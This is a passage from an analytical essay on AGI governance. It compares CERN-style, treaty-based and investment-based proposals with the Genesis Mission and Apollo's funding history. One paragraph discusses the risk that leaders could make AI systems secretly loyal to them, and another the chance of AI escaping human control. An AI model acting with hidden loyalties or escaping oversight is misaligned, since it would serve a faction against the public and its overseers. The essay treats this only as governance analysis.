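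The United States shared control of Intelsat even though it had the technology and money to build the satellite system alone. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose own network would probably have been ready sooner but would have served mainly rich countries. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a leading state will sometimes share a valuable technology, but weaker evidence that sharing is quick. The civilian satellites were also easier to share because armed forces had their own classified ones, whereas a single AGI system might serve both civilian and military purposes.

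The United States accepted a smaller share later because it cared most about the early decisions. Forethought's 2025 paper acknowledges that the United States might refuse the same bargain over AGI if it expected its lead to grow. The paper takes no position on whether countries should build AGI together.

A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), does tentatively take a position, and includes a draft treaty. The founders would be nine democracies: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. The note leaves out Taiwan, which is also important to that supply, to make it easier for China to join later.

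Countries and companies would fund the programme by buying shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The treaty would reserve 10 per cent for countries that follow its rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies would share the profits but have no vote.

The project would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval to train a model elsewhere with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. This would give the project a temporary monopoly and therefore a chance to pause for a few months at a dangerous point. According to the note, AGI would arrive sooner as a result, but the extra control would be worth it.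 The tradeoff would be a bad one if the members then failed to agree on a pause.

The United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights or deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States might reach two-thirds of the votes by itself. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only shares with votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or just over two-thirds. It would then need only the agreement of five other founders.

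Under the design, the leaders of every founding country would have switches to shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the group. Forethought published the note as work in progress and has reservations about the proposal, including that the project could be bureaucratic, make bad decisions and concentrate more power than well-regulated companies would have.

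### Consent given in public

These proposals share an argument about consent. AGI could harm or transform the lives of people who have no part in building it, so those people should have a say in whether and how it is built, which is impossible if they don't know about the project.

Brundage makes the case most fully. He thinks everyone should share the benefits of AGI because everyone bears the risk, and that neither a company's profits nor one government's interests should determine what happens. He wants the public to discuss questions such as whether the next advance is worth a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Chessen and Martell argue that democracy depends on spreading power, and that a secret central project would concentrate it in a few hands. Petropoulos and colleagues want citizens to be able to hold their governments responsible for the institution's strategy.

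This is a strong argument for open legal authority but a weaker one for open results, because voters can approve a goal and a level of risk without seeing the model's weights. Voters can't remove a government over a programme they have never heard of, which weakens the reply a defender of secrecy might make, that they consent to secret programmes by electing the governments that run them. Even most members of Congress had no chance to object to the Manhattan Project.

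None of the proposals fully meets the standard this argument sets, though. Under the Apollo model, only Americans would have a say, although the risks would reach everyone else. Forethought's note admits that having a small group of founders is unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any real international control. All these plans fail if everyone affected must consent, but requiring only a vote in one legislature would allow even a purely national project that aims at military dominance.

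Consent also requires the possibility of refusal. A legislature could reject any of these programmes at the start, but stopping one after it had spent hundreds of billions would be much harder. Brundage asks how members could wind down a collaboration that had failed, but does not answer the question.

All four designs would keep some things secret. Chessen and Martell regard the most expensive models as national assets that need protection from theft. Brundage wants weight security at the highest of RAND's five levels, which is meant to stop even the top-priority operations of the most capable states. He would also experiment with dividing technical secrets among staff, so that one leaker could reveal only part of them, but he worries that too much compartmentalization would make the project impossible for outsiders to trust. He thinks hiding the whole project would alarm competitors and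 make the project less secure, because fewer experts could criticise its defences.

The proposals therefore describe publicly authorized programmes that would be partly classified, and Aschenbrenner's might be one too. He disagrees with Brundage and Forethought more about which countries should control the weights, and for what purpose, than about whether to guard them.

### One name for several plans

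The table compares the four designs that give enough detail.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | What it publishes | Builds AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessen and Martell | US government | Not specified | Not specified | Not directly |
| Brundage | Member companies and countries | Not settled, with wide public input | Some research and weaker models | Yes |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU, member countries and companies | Board of member countries | Most research, and models until they are too dangerous | Possibly later |
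| Forethought | Countries and companies that buy shares | Member countries, with a US majority | Weights only after a two-thirds vote | Yes |

People use "CERN for AI" to describe conflicting plans. Hassabis has a worldwide effort in mind. Brundage wants American leadership, whereas the Centre for Future Generations wants to make Europe less dependent on American companies and leaves the United States out of the founding group. The plans also differ on security. Brundage would reach RAND's fifth security level before members pooled their most advanced work, but Juijn and colleagues would start their upper tier at the third or fourth level and raise it later if necessary.

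Some governments, including Germany and the Netherlands, would have to choose between Forethought's organisation and the European institution. Both countries would be founders of the first, which would forbid them to train a frontier model elsewhere without its approval. As EU members, they would also be natural founders of the second, which might want to train one. According to Forethought's note, a rival project could be useful because allies could threaten to build their own AGI to get better terms from Washington. That use would end once they signed the treaty.

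Brundage himself has doubts about the term "CERN for AI". He lists nine questions that his definition leaves open, including what the project's goal would be, who its members would be, and whether it would replace private AI development or work alongside it. He wasn't sure he would keep using the term, and only slightly preferred it to "Manhattan Project for AI", which he considers similarly vague. He chose it because he believes that how people first frame a technology affects what they later do with it. A law or treaty would have to settle most of these questions, and some current supporters of a CERN for AI would probably oppose the result.

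## The case against any government AGI project

Some people reject open and secret government projects alike. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AGI to companies and let people all over the world buy shares in them. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that the West should merge its AGI work into one project, whoever runs it. Others think nobody should build AGI yet.

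### Shares in place of a state project

In Bostrom's model, one or more companies that investors from any country can invest in develop AGI under rules set by a government. He thinks the present arrangement is already fairly close to this, so the model is partly an argument for keeping it, and in particular for not nationalizing the companies.

His most detailed example is a single American company, "AGI Corp". Citizens and governments of rival states could own part of it, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. The US government would set safety standards and could stop development until the company met them. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell their shares. The company could put some data centres abroad so that the US government could not seize everything if it broke its promise. Several countries might also hold cryptographic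 keys, and the data centres would shut down if too few of those countries kept sending signed messages.

Bostrom prefers this to a new CERN or Intelsat partly because courts already have long experience with property law. In a later version of the paper, he adds that Congress can override a treaty with a later law, whereas the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners, including foreign ones, when it takes their property. He admits that there have been exceptions, such as in 1935, when the Supreme Court let the government cancel promises to pay debts in gold. Even with fair compensation, foreign shareholders whom the US government bought out would have no say over AGI.

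He also hopes that rivals who own part of the project will have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. He expects only a small effect, and accepts that shares would not currently persuade China to give up its own work.

According to the LessWrong article *open global investment comparisons and critique*, critics of Bostrom's open global investment model object that China restricts foreign investment and controls its companies closely, and that even the United States may be unable to make believable promises. Bostrom answers that this affects whether countries will adopt the model, not whether they should. This answer is weak because he recommends the model largely for being realistic.

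The cryptographer Wei Dai objected on different grounds in a reply to Bostrom, arguing that the model would reward founders and early investors with enormous wealth when he thinks they have made catastrophe more likely. (He says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion.) Bostrom responded that taking their gains afterwards would be unfair because they had followed the existing rules, but that governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily.

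### The ownership figures

Bostrom points out that a US national project would exclude the 95.8 per cent of the world's population who live outside the United States. This challenges the common assumption that a government project would represent more people than a company would.

He also compares Gini coefficients, which measure inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. He estimates the coefficient for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. For a US project, it would be about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake.

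The second figure is a Gini coefficient, calculated by ordering the world's people from the smallest stake to the largest and plotting the running total of the share they own. For a US project, the total stays at zero for the first 95.8 per cent of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under the line is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, or 0.021. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice that area, or 0.958.

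When a fraction *p* of the population shares everything equally and the rest own nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Worldwide shareholding, at 0.90 to 0.92, is therefore as unequal as a world in which 8 to 10 per cent of people share everything equally. By this measure, ownership would be roughly twice as broad as under a US project, but most people would still own almost nothing.

A project run by several governments could spread ownership as evenly as a company could. The nine founding countries in Forethought's draft treaty have about 760 million people, or 9 per cent of the world. If all of them had equal stakes, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.91, though the draft would give Americans more. Adding India would reduce it to about 0.73. Bostrom's comparison is a good argument against ownership by one country, but it doesn't show that companies are fairer than governments.

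His estimate for shares is also uncertain. He started from the coefficient for all wealth, about 0.89, and inferred a higher one for shares because financial assets are more concentrated. Founders and early backers hold large stakes in the leading AI companies, so ownership of AGI could be less equal than ownership of shares in general. But governments around the world would tax some of the profits and spend the revenue on people who own no shares.

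These figures measure who would get the money, but control could be much more concentrated. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, a second class carries ten, and a third, which might go to founders, carries 1,000. He says the numbers are only illustrative. With these numbers, if founders held 1 per cent of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 1,000 votes for every 99 held by others, or 91 per cent of the total.

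Shareholders would still have unequal power if every share had equal voting rights. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the public shares held in the country, so they could outvote all other American shareholders combined. Three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom compares them to elected politicians, who also decide on behalf of many others. However, citizens have one vote each and can vote a politician out, while a fund's customers can only move their money elsewhere.

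Bostrom's best reply is that someone in Kenya cannot vote in US elections either. A Kenyan pension fund could at least buy shares, and he suggests that charities and governments could buy them for people too poor to invest.

### One project or several

Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. If there were only one, the US government might help it buy its competitors or make it illegal for them to operate. Most of Hadshar and Davidson's objections to a central project would then apply to AGI Corp too.

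Hadshar and Davidson worry most about the concentration of power. Competing companies have to sell good systems at reasonable prices, so many people get to use them. They also employ experts who can recognise and expose a competitor's misconduct. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. Its leaders could more easily make its systems secretly loyal to them, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect it. The project would probably also work closely with the president, leaving the country with fewer independent centres of power. Hadshar and Davidson think all this would make a coup, and even a permanent dictatorship, more likely.

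A legislature could write safeguards into the project's charter, such as a right for companies to adapt and sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such safeguards would last, because a project with enough power could ignore them. If the project were public, its published budgets and test results would help outsiders notice an abuse of power, but those outsiders would still have no comparable AI with which to resist it.

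The effects on speed and security are less clear. A single project would end most of the racing between Western companies, and could work faster by combining their chips. But China might speed up in response, and politicians who had justified the project as a race against China would find it hard to pause it. A single project would also have fewer systems to guard, though thieves would have more reason to attack them.

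In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson conclude only that centralization is "probably net bad". They put the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control below 10 per cent, and acknowledge that a higher figure could change their conclusion because ending the race between companies would then matter more. They also think how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are. Their argument is weaker against a government project that competes with companies, such as the European institution proposed by the Centre for Future Generations.

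### Halting development

People who want a halt care less about who owns AGI than about whether anyone can control it. Barnett and Scher think governments should build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and until the public strongly supports building it. A public vote on an AGI programme would provide some evidence about public support, but none about whether scientists think superintelligence can be built safely.

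A halt would also require governments to track advanced chips, inspect data centres and punish anyone who broke the rules. They can probably do this while the most advanced models need enormous data centres, but it will get harder if researchers learn to train them with less computing power. A state could also cheat by running a secret project, so supporters of a halt have their own reason to oppose classification.

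Delaying AGI would delay its medical and economic benefits for everyone. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is and whether researchers would use the extra time to make one less likely.

Bostrom accepts that a pause would suit a different proposal better than his own, although the host government in his model could order one. His model might also make a pause harder to get. He wants influential people to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation. A pause would cost them money, so they would probably oppose that too.

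### Whether a state can still lead

A government that wanted to build AGI itself would have to compete with companies that spend far more than Apollo did. At its peak, Apollo took 0.4 per cent of US GDP, which would be about $126 billion a year in today's economy of roughly $31.5 trillion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is almost six times the Apollo figure, and the average of about $180 billion per company also exceeds it.

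The real gap is smaller because the $725 billion also pays for ordinary cloud computing, Amazon's warehouses and other things that have little to do with AGI, and because the four companies duplicate some of one another's work. The United States could also afford to match the full sum, which is about 2.3 per cent of its GDP and less than it spends on defence. Matching it would be much harder for other governments. Under the Centre for Future Generations' plan, Europe would spend in a year about what the four companies planned to spend in a week.

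Besides spending money, a government can order chip makers to serve it first or take over data centres that companies have already built. The United States could therefore probably still lead if it took control of the companies or hired them. It is much less likely to lead by starting its own laboratory with an Apollo-sized budget.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the main public AI programme in the United States, is far smaller than Apollo and has a different purpose. President Trump's executive order of November 2025 put the Department of Energy in charge. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the mission aims to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade. Researchers get access to data, supercomputers and AI models to work on problems such as fusion power, chip design and extracting critical minerals.

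None of this work aims to build AGI, but the Genesis Mission has a military side. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* reported that the Pentagon and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons will use AI to speed up the design and testing of weapons components.

The government also depends on companies for much of the AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) names Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia among the partners, and reports that the mission needs the large AI supercomputers such companies own. Companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help.

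On 22 July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described commitments by more than 15 federal agencies. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), released the same day, named 278 projects. Those projects came from a separate $293 million call for applications and do not share the $5 billion. The largest would receive $60 million over three years for work on nuclear energy, but the department warned that selecting a project did not commit it to funding that project. In October it announced another $159 million in awards, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026).

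The $5 billion covers more than one year. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion the following year. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, promised more than $400 million for 20 test beds.

Congress has been less generous than the administration wanted. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, said he had launched much of it with money Congress appropriated for 2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. For 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. By 23 November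 2026, Congress had still not passed a 2027 appropriation for the mission, and the department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary law due to expire on 11 December. A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices, which is roughly what the four companies planned to spend every six hours.

Some of the money might also come at the expense of other research. According to Zhang, Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. But the president's 2027 budget request would cut NSF funding from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

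The mission's goal came from a presidential order rather than a law, so it began as a public programme without public authorization. In the dispute over money, Congress used the control that open budgets give it. The dispute also suggests that an openly funded AGI programme would struggle to get hundreds of billions of dollars unless Congress became much more worried about China or the companies.

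### Paying companies to build

A government can also lead by paying companies to do the work. The United States did this for COVID-19 vaccines with Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020. It supported six vaccine candidates that used three techniques, so the programme could survive several failures. It paid for mass production before trials had finished and ordered doses in advance. Moderna received money for development as well as orders. Pfizer took no development money from the programme but got a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, on the condition that regulators authorized its vaccine.

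Regulators authorized both vaccines that December, about seven months after Warp Speed began. The programme missed its original target of 300 million doses by January 2021, and some of the other candidates arrived much later or never reached the American public. Like the Manhattan Project, Warp Speed relied on basic science that researchers had already done, in this case over decades.

The same method would probably do less to speed up AGI. Vaccine makers needed the government to take on the risk of building factories for products that might fail. The leading AI companies already have customers, as well as investors willing to take very large risks. Government money would be more useful for work that companies have less reason to fund, such as protecting model weights from foreign spies or testing whether a model is safe.

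Regulators could measure whether a vaccine worked. They wanted it to prevent at least half of the cases that would otherwise occur, and they could reject a vaccine that another part of the government had already paid for. An AI programme could copy that separation between buyer and regulator, but it would first need tests that experts trusted.

Warp Speed was only partly open. Congress approved the money publicly, but officials arranged some large contracts through a private intermediary and published many of the terms with redactions. An AGI programme that relied on contractors would face similar demands for commercial secrecy.

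### What companies owe the public

Companies have their own reasons for secrecy. Bostrom lists disclosure rules among the reasons several leading AI companies had not gone public by 2025, because a company that sells shares to the public has to reveal information that competitors could use. He suggests that regulators could waive some of these rules, or that the company could list in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda, where it would have to disclose less. Anyone with enough money could then invest, but the public might learn very little about the company's work.

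Companies can choose to consider the public interest. According to *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, OpenAI and Anthropic have given their boards unusually wide freedom to consider people other than shareholders. But the public can't elect or dismiss those boards. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) objects that companies with duties to investors claim authority over everyone's future, even though public money paid for much of the research behind their products. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests turning the leading laboratories into collectively owned non-profits. This would weaken the profit motive without creating a state project, but the new owners could still keep secrets.

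The stakes would be highest if the first organisation to build AGI became in effect a world government, a possibility raised in Forethought's *AGI and World Government*. In that case, private development would leave power with a chief executive or the largest shareholders. A government would have a better claim to that power, but only if citizens could hold it accountable. If the project were classified, citizens might know less about it than shareholders know about a listed American company, which must give them audited accounts every year.

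## Apollo and the speed of openly funded programmes

A legislature must approve funding for a publicly authorized programme every year, which can delay the work, as the Genesis Mission's trouble over its 2027 budget shows. Apollo's funding also required a yearly vote, yet American astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, eight years and two months after President Kennedy proposed the landing. Apollo's detailed public records make it possible to estimate how much the open process delayed the programme.

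### Kennedy's request

The Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit on 12 April 1961. Two days later Robert Seamans, the general manager of NASA (the US civilian space agency), testified before a House committee. His memoir, NASA's *Project Apollo*, reprints part of the hearing. NASA was then aiming for a Moon landing in 1969 or 1970. David King, a congressman from Utah, said this meant losing to the Soviets, and offered to support a faster programme "regardless of the cost". Seamans admitted that 1967 might be possible, which annoyed the White House because Kennedy had not yet decided whether to go to the Moon. One Republican, Edgar Chenoweth, doubted that a landing justified neglecting other programmes, but most of the pressure from Congress was for more speed.

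On 8 May NASA and the Defense Department recommended a Moon landing to Vice President Johnson. They admitted that the United States would have to show the world its plans and its failures: "Our cards are and will be face up—theirs are face down." But when Alan Shepard became the first American in space on 5 May, officials thought the coverage was so favourable because NASA had let everyone watch.

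Kennedy put the idea to Congress on 25 May. In the speech, which NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* reprints, he asked for $531 million for the coming financial year and estimated another $7–9 billion over the next five years. He told members that the final judgement was theirs, and that it would be better not to start than to go halfway.

Congress authorized NASA's enlarged budget on 21 July and appropriated the money on 17 August, twelve weeks after Kennedy's speech. NASA's planners started work before either vote. On 2 May, before Kennedy announced the landing, Seamans set up a full-time group to study it.

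### The money year by year

Apollo's budget line grew from $29.5 million in the original request for 1962 to $617 million in the final appropriation for 1963, according to Apollo Explorer's *Appendix 5*. The table uses the historical data book that NASA (2023) put online. The table's amounts are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and cover the whole agency, except in the last column, which gives NASA's commitments for Apollo's research and development.

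| Financial year | Requested | Authorized | Appropriated | Cut from request | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.67 | 6.3% | 0.45 |
| 1963 | 3.79 | 3.74 | 3.67 | 3.0% | 1.16 |
| 1964 | 5.71 | 5.35 | 5.10 | 10.7% | 2.23 |
| 1965 | 5.30 | 5.23 | 5.25 | 1.0% | 2.71 |
| 1966 | 5.26 | 5.19 | 5.18 | 1.6% | 2.97 |
| 1967 | 5.01 | 5.00 | 4.97 | 0.9% | 2.88 |
| 1968 | 5.10 | 4.87 | 4.59 | 10.0% | 2.54 |

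(The 1965 request leaves out $141 million that NASA wanted in order to repair the previous year's cut. Congress granted about half of it, which is why the appropriation exceeds that year's authorization.)

Congress trimmed every request but made only two large cuts. According to a summary of congressional support held by the Richard Nixon Presidential Library, the cut for 1964 kept Apollo from moving as fast as NASA wanted, and the cut for 1968 fell on proposed new programmes, such as a nuclear rocket engine. The cut for 1964 was about as large as NASA's cuts ever get. The Planetary Society's *NASA's historical PBR request vs. Congressional appropriation* finds that Congress gives the agency about 2 per cent less than presidents request on average, and has never cut a request by more than 11 per cent.

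The 1964 budget is the best evidence that open funding slowed Apollo. In late 1962 James Webb, NASA's administrator, told Kennedy that NASA could land on the Moon in late 1967 if it got $3.7 billion for 1963 and $6.2 billion for 1964. A landing in late 1966 would take another $1.7 billion over the two years. Kennedy's administration then requested $5.7 billion for 1964, about $0.5 billion less than Webb had said a 1967 landing required, and Congress cut another $0.6 billion, providing $5.1 billion. A president who could have spent the money in secret might still have made the first cut.

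Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, apparently told Kennedy in September 1962 that extra money could bring the Moon landing forward by up to a year. Holmes and NASA's administrator, James Webb, argued over whether to ask Congress for it, according to Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo*.

Congress also passed NASA's appropriation late in each of these seven years. The financial year then began on 1 July. The earliest appropriation came six and a half weeks into the year, and the one for the 1964 financial year came on 19 December 1963. Temporary laws usually let agencies keep spending at about the old rate, but this did more harm to a programme meant to grow by a third in a year than to one with a steady budget.

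Members also examined costs closely. In Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a NASA official tells a House subcommittee that the Moon rocket's launch complex will cost $481,576,000. The acting chairman, Emilio Daddario, kept calling this "over $500 million" and reminded him that the 1962 estimate had been closer to $400 million. Vannevar Bush avoided this kind of questioning by hiding the Manhattan Project's budget. The questioning must have taken up officials' time, but NASA still rolled a full-size test version of the rocket out to the launch pad in May 1966.

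### Webb's margins

Apollo met its deadline partly because Webb had asked for a later one. The White House's draft of Kennedy's speech promised a landing in 1967. American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position* describes how Webb persuaded the speechwriter to change this to the end of the decade, which gave NASA another two years to solve problems. If the draft had stood, NASA would have missed its target by more than a year and a half.

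Webb did something similar with the cost. A NASA study group led by George Low had estimated about $7 billion in February 1961, but it left out the Gemini flights, on which astronauts would practise for the Moon, and allowed too little for buildings and operations. The Strategist retells a story in which managers padded a figure of about $7 billion to $10–12 billion, and Webb then raised it to $20 billion. He called the difference an "administrator's discount" on NASA's ability to predict costs. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* also has Webb raising the figure to $20 billion, but from $10 billion. His caution caused a short delay at the start, because the figure led Kennedy to put off a decision that April, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*.

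Whether Apollo kept to $20 billion depends on which costs are included. NASA's official total for 1960–73 is $19.4 billion. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the total at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 money, because it includes ground facilities, salaries and overheads. In December 1960, President Eisenhower's science adviser had given him a range of $26–38 billion. Kennedy's $7–9 billion covered only five years and was far below the full cost. An open budget can still contain a poor forecast, but outsiders can check the forecast afterwards. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* explains how the Planetary Society rebuilt Apollo's spending year by year from the budget documents NASA had sent to Congress.

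### Flights as milestones

NASA divided the journey to the Moon into flights that anyone could follow, each testing something needed for the landing. John Glenn orbited the Earth in February 1962. The Gemini crews practised meeting and docking with other spacecraft. In June 1966 an unmanned probe, Surveyor, landed softly on the Moon, and its photographs showed perhaps an inch of dust. This mattered because the astronomer Thomas Gold had argued that the dust might be deep enough for a lander to sink into.

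The failures were public as well. In one early test a rocket stayed upright on its pad while its parachute came out and fell over the top, and the photographs embarrassed the agency. NASA's project teams then agreed on a stricter definition of success, which required a mission to achieve all its stated objectives. About 55 per cent of missions did so in the early 1960s and about 80 per cent by the middle of the decade. But NASA's own general manager made the final judgement, so the public could see whether a rocket had flown but had to trust NASA about whether the flight had met its objectives. An AI programme that set and marked its own tests would require much more trust, since outsiders would have no launch to watch.

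In November 1967 NASA first flew the Saturn V, the rocket that would carry astronauts to the Moon. It tested all three stages at once instead of adding them one by one over several flights. More than 1,000 journalists, some of them Soviet, attended the press conference the day before. They asked Robert Seamans, NASA's deputy administrator, whether testing all the stages together was too risky. The flight succeeded. Evidently, fear of a public failure had not made NASA cautious, at least with unmanned rockets.

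### Public opinion

*Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) collects polls showing that, despite all this attention, most Americans throughout the 1960s thought Apollo was not worth its cost. The exception was July 1969, when 53 per cent thought it was. HuffPost reported a 1967 poll in which 46 per cent opposed landing a man on the Moon and 43 per cent supported it. By April 1970, according to The New Atlantis, 56 per cent said the landing had not been worth the money. Question wording affects the answers, but the polls mostly agree.

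Launius concludes that Kennedy chose the Moon because of the Cold War and that voters merely went along. In a later paper, *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal* (2017), he finds that a small group of supporters has kept NASA going while most people accept whatever it is already doing. Apollo also employed about 300,000 people, which gave many members of Congress a reason to vote for it.

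Apollo won every vote in Congress that it needed, although polls suggest it would often have lost a referendum. This complicates the argument that an AGI programme needs public authority because people should consent to its risks. Apollo also gives little support to Chessen and Martell's hope that an open programme would win public trust, though it does suggest that such a programme can survive for a decade without being popular.

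### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in a sealed capsule on top of an unfuelled rocket when a fire started in the cabin. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut with a force of about four tons. Within about 14 seconds of the first report of fire, the signals from the astronauts' suits were failing, and soon afterwards the pressure burst the capsule. All three men died from the smoke.

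President Johnson let NASA conduct its own investigation of the Apollo 1 fire. A presidential commission would have held sessions in public, but Seamans notes that such commissions often take more than a year. NASA's review board met in private, giving up some openness to get a faster answer. About 5,000 scientists, engineers and technicians worked on the investigation, and the board reported on 5 April, less than ten weeks after the fire. Meanwhile, Seamans visited Cape Canaveral and wrote progress reports, which Webb passed to the president, Congress and then the press. The *New York Times* printed the first in full.

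The board could not identify the exact source of the spark, but it described the conditions that had made the fire deadly. NASA had filled a sealed cabin with pure oxygen at high pressure. The cabin contained vulnerable wiring and a lot of flammable material, and the crew had no quick way out. Earlier capsules had used pure oxygen safely in space at about a quarter of that pressure. At the pressure NASA used on the ground, nobody could put out a fire. Seamans blames an error of engineering judgement that everyone shared. NASA had tested its equipment for vibration, temperature and pressure, but it had never set fire to a dummy capsule.

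At a Senate space committee hearing on 27 February, Senator Walter Mondale asked about a report on North American Aviation, the company that had built the capsule. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, who directed the Apollo programme, had sent a team to examine the company, and the team had found faulty workmanship and poor organisation. NASA had never shown the findings to Congress. Webb referred Mondale's question to Phillips and to George Mueller, the head of human spaceflight, and both said they knew of no such report. Seamans suspected that Mondale had seen the team's slides, so he told the committee that NASA did review its contractors from time to time.

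In the car afterwards, Webb berated Seamans for volunteering information when the hearings could affect millions of dollars. Back at headquarters, NASA's lawyer brought Seamans a bound copy of the slides, which began with the words "This report".

The committee concluded in January 1968 that the problems Phillips found had not caused the fire, but that NASA should have told it about them. Mondale added a statement accusing the agency of evasiveness. Congress knew the cost of the launch complex to the nearest thousand dollars from public laws and budgets, but these did not include the most useful information about the programme, which was that NASA considered its main spacecraft contractor careless.

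Fuller disclosure probably would not have saved the astronauts. The review board learned that neither the crew nor the engineers had thought a fire likely, so a senator who read Phillips's findings would probably not have thought so either. Scrutiny worked much better after the accident. NASA designed a hatch that opened outwards within seconds, replaced much of the flammable material in the cabin and suits, and rewrote its emergency procedures. It also began filling the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad, and created a flight safety office. Boeing took on ensuring that all the parts of the rocket and spacecraft worked together.

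The first Apollo crew was due to fly on 21 February 1967. Another crew made that flight on 11 October 1968, almost 20 months late. The Moon landing was probably delayed by less, because neither the Saturn V nor the lunar lander was ready in early 1967. A secret programme could have skipped the hearings, but it would still have had to rebuild the capsule, and NASA's engineers were already doing that while Webb and his colleagues testified.

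### Apollo and the Manhattan Project in numbers

The figures in this table come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Financial years | 1942–46 (5 years) | 1960–73 (14 years) |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
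| Average per year in 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% |

The Manhattan Project took less than half as long as Apollo. Roosevelt tentatively approved it in January 1942, and its first bomb exploded three and a half years later. But because the country was at war, the project could take almost any worker or material it wanted, which would have sped up an open programme too. The last two rows also reflect the difference between war and peace. The same share of GDP was a smaller share of the federal budget during the war, because federal spending was then around 40 per cent of GDP, compared with about 18 per cent at Apollo's peak.

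Cost estimates for the secret Manhattan Project were less accurate than those for Apollo. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942–44, and the project cost almost fifteen times as much. Apollo cost roughly three to four times Low's first estimate, and its cost was much closer to Webb's. The comparison is partly unfair to the Manhattan Project, whose engineers had to build kinds of factory that had never existed.

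The Congressional Research Service adds a third case, federal research on energy technology after the 1973 oil crisis. This research was as open as Apollo and cost more, at $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, but people generally consider it less successful. The Service attributes the difference largely to goals and customers. The government wanted energy to be cheap, clean and secure all at once, and it needed private companies to want the results. In the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the government had one goal and was its own customer. AGI resembles energy more closely in both respects, because there is no agreed test for it and most of its users would be private.

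### Open programmes that were slow or cancelled

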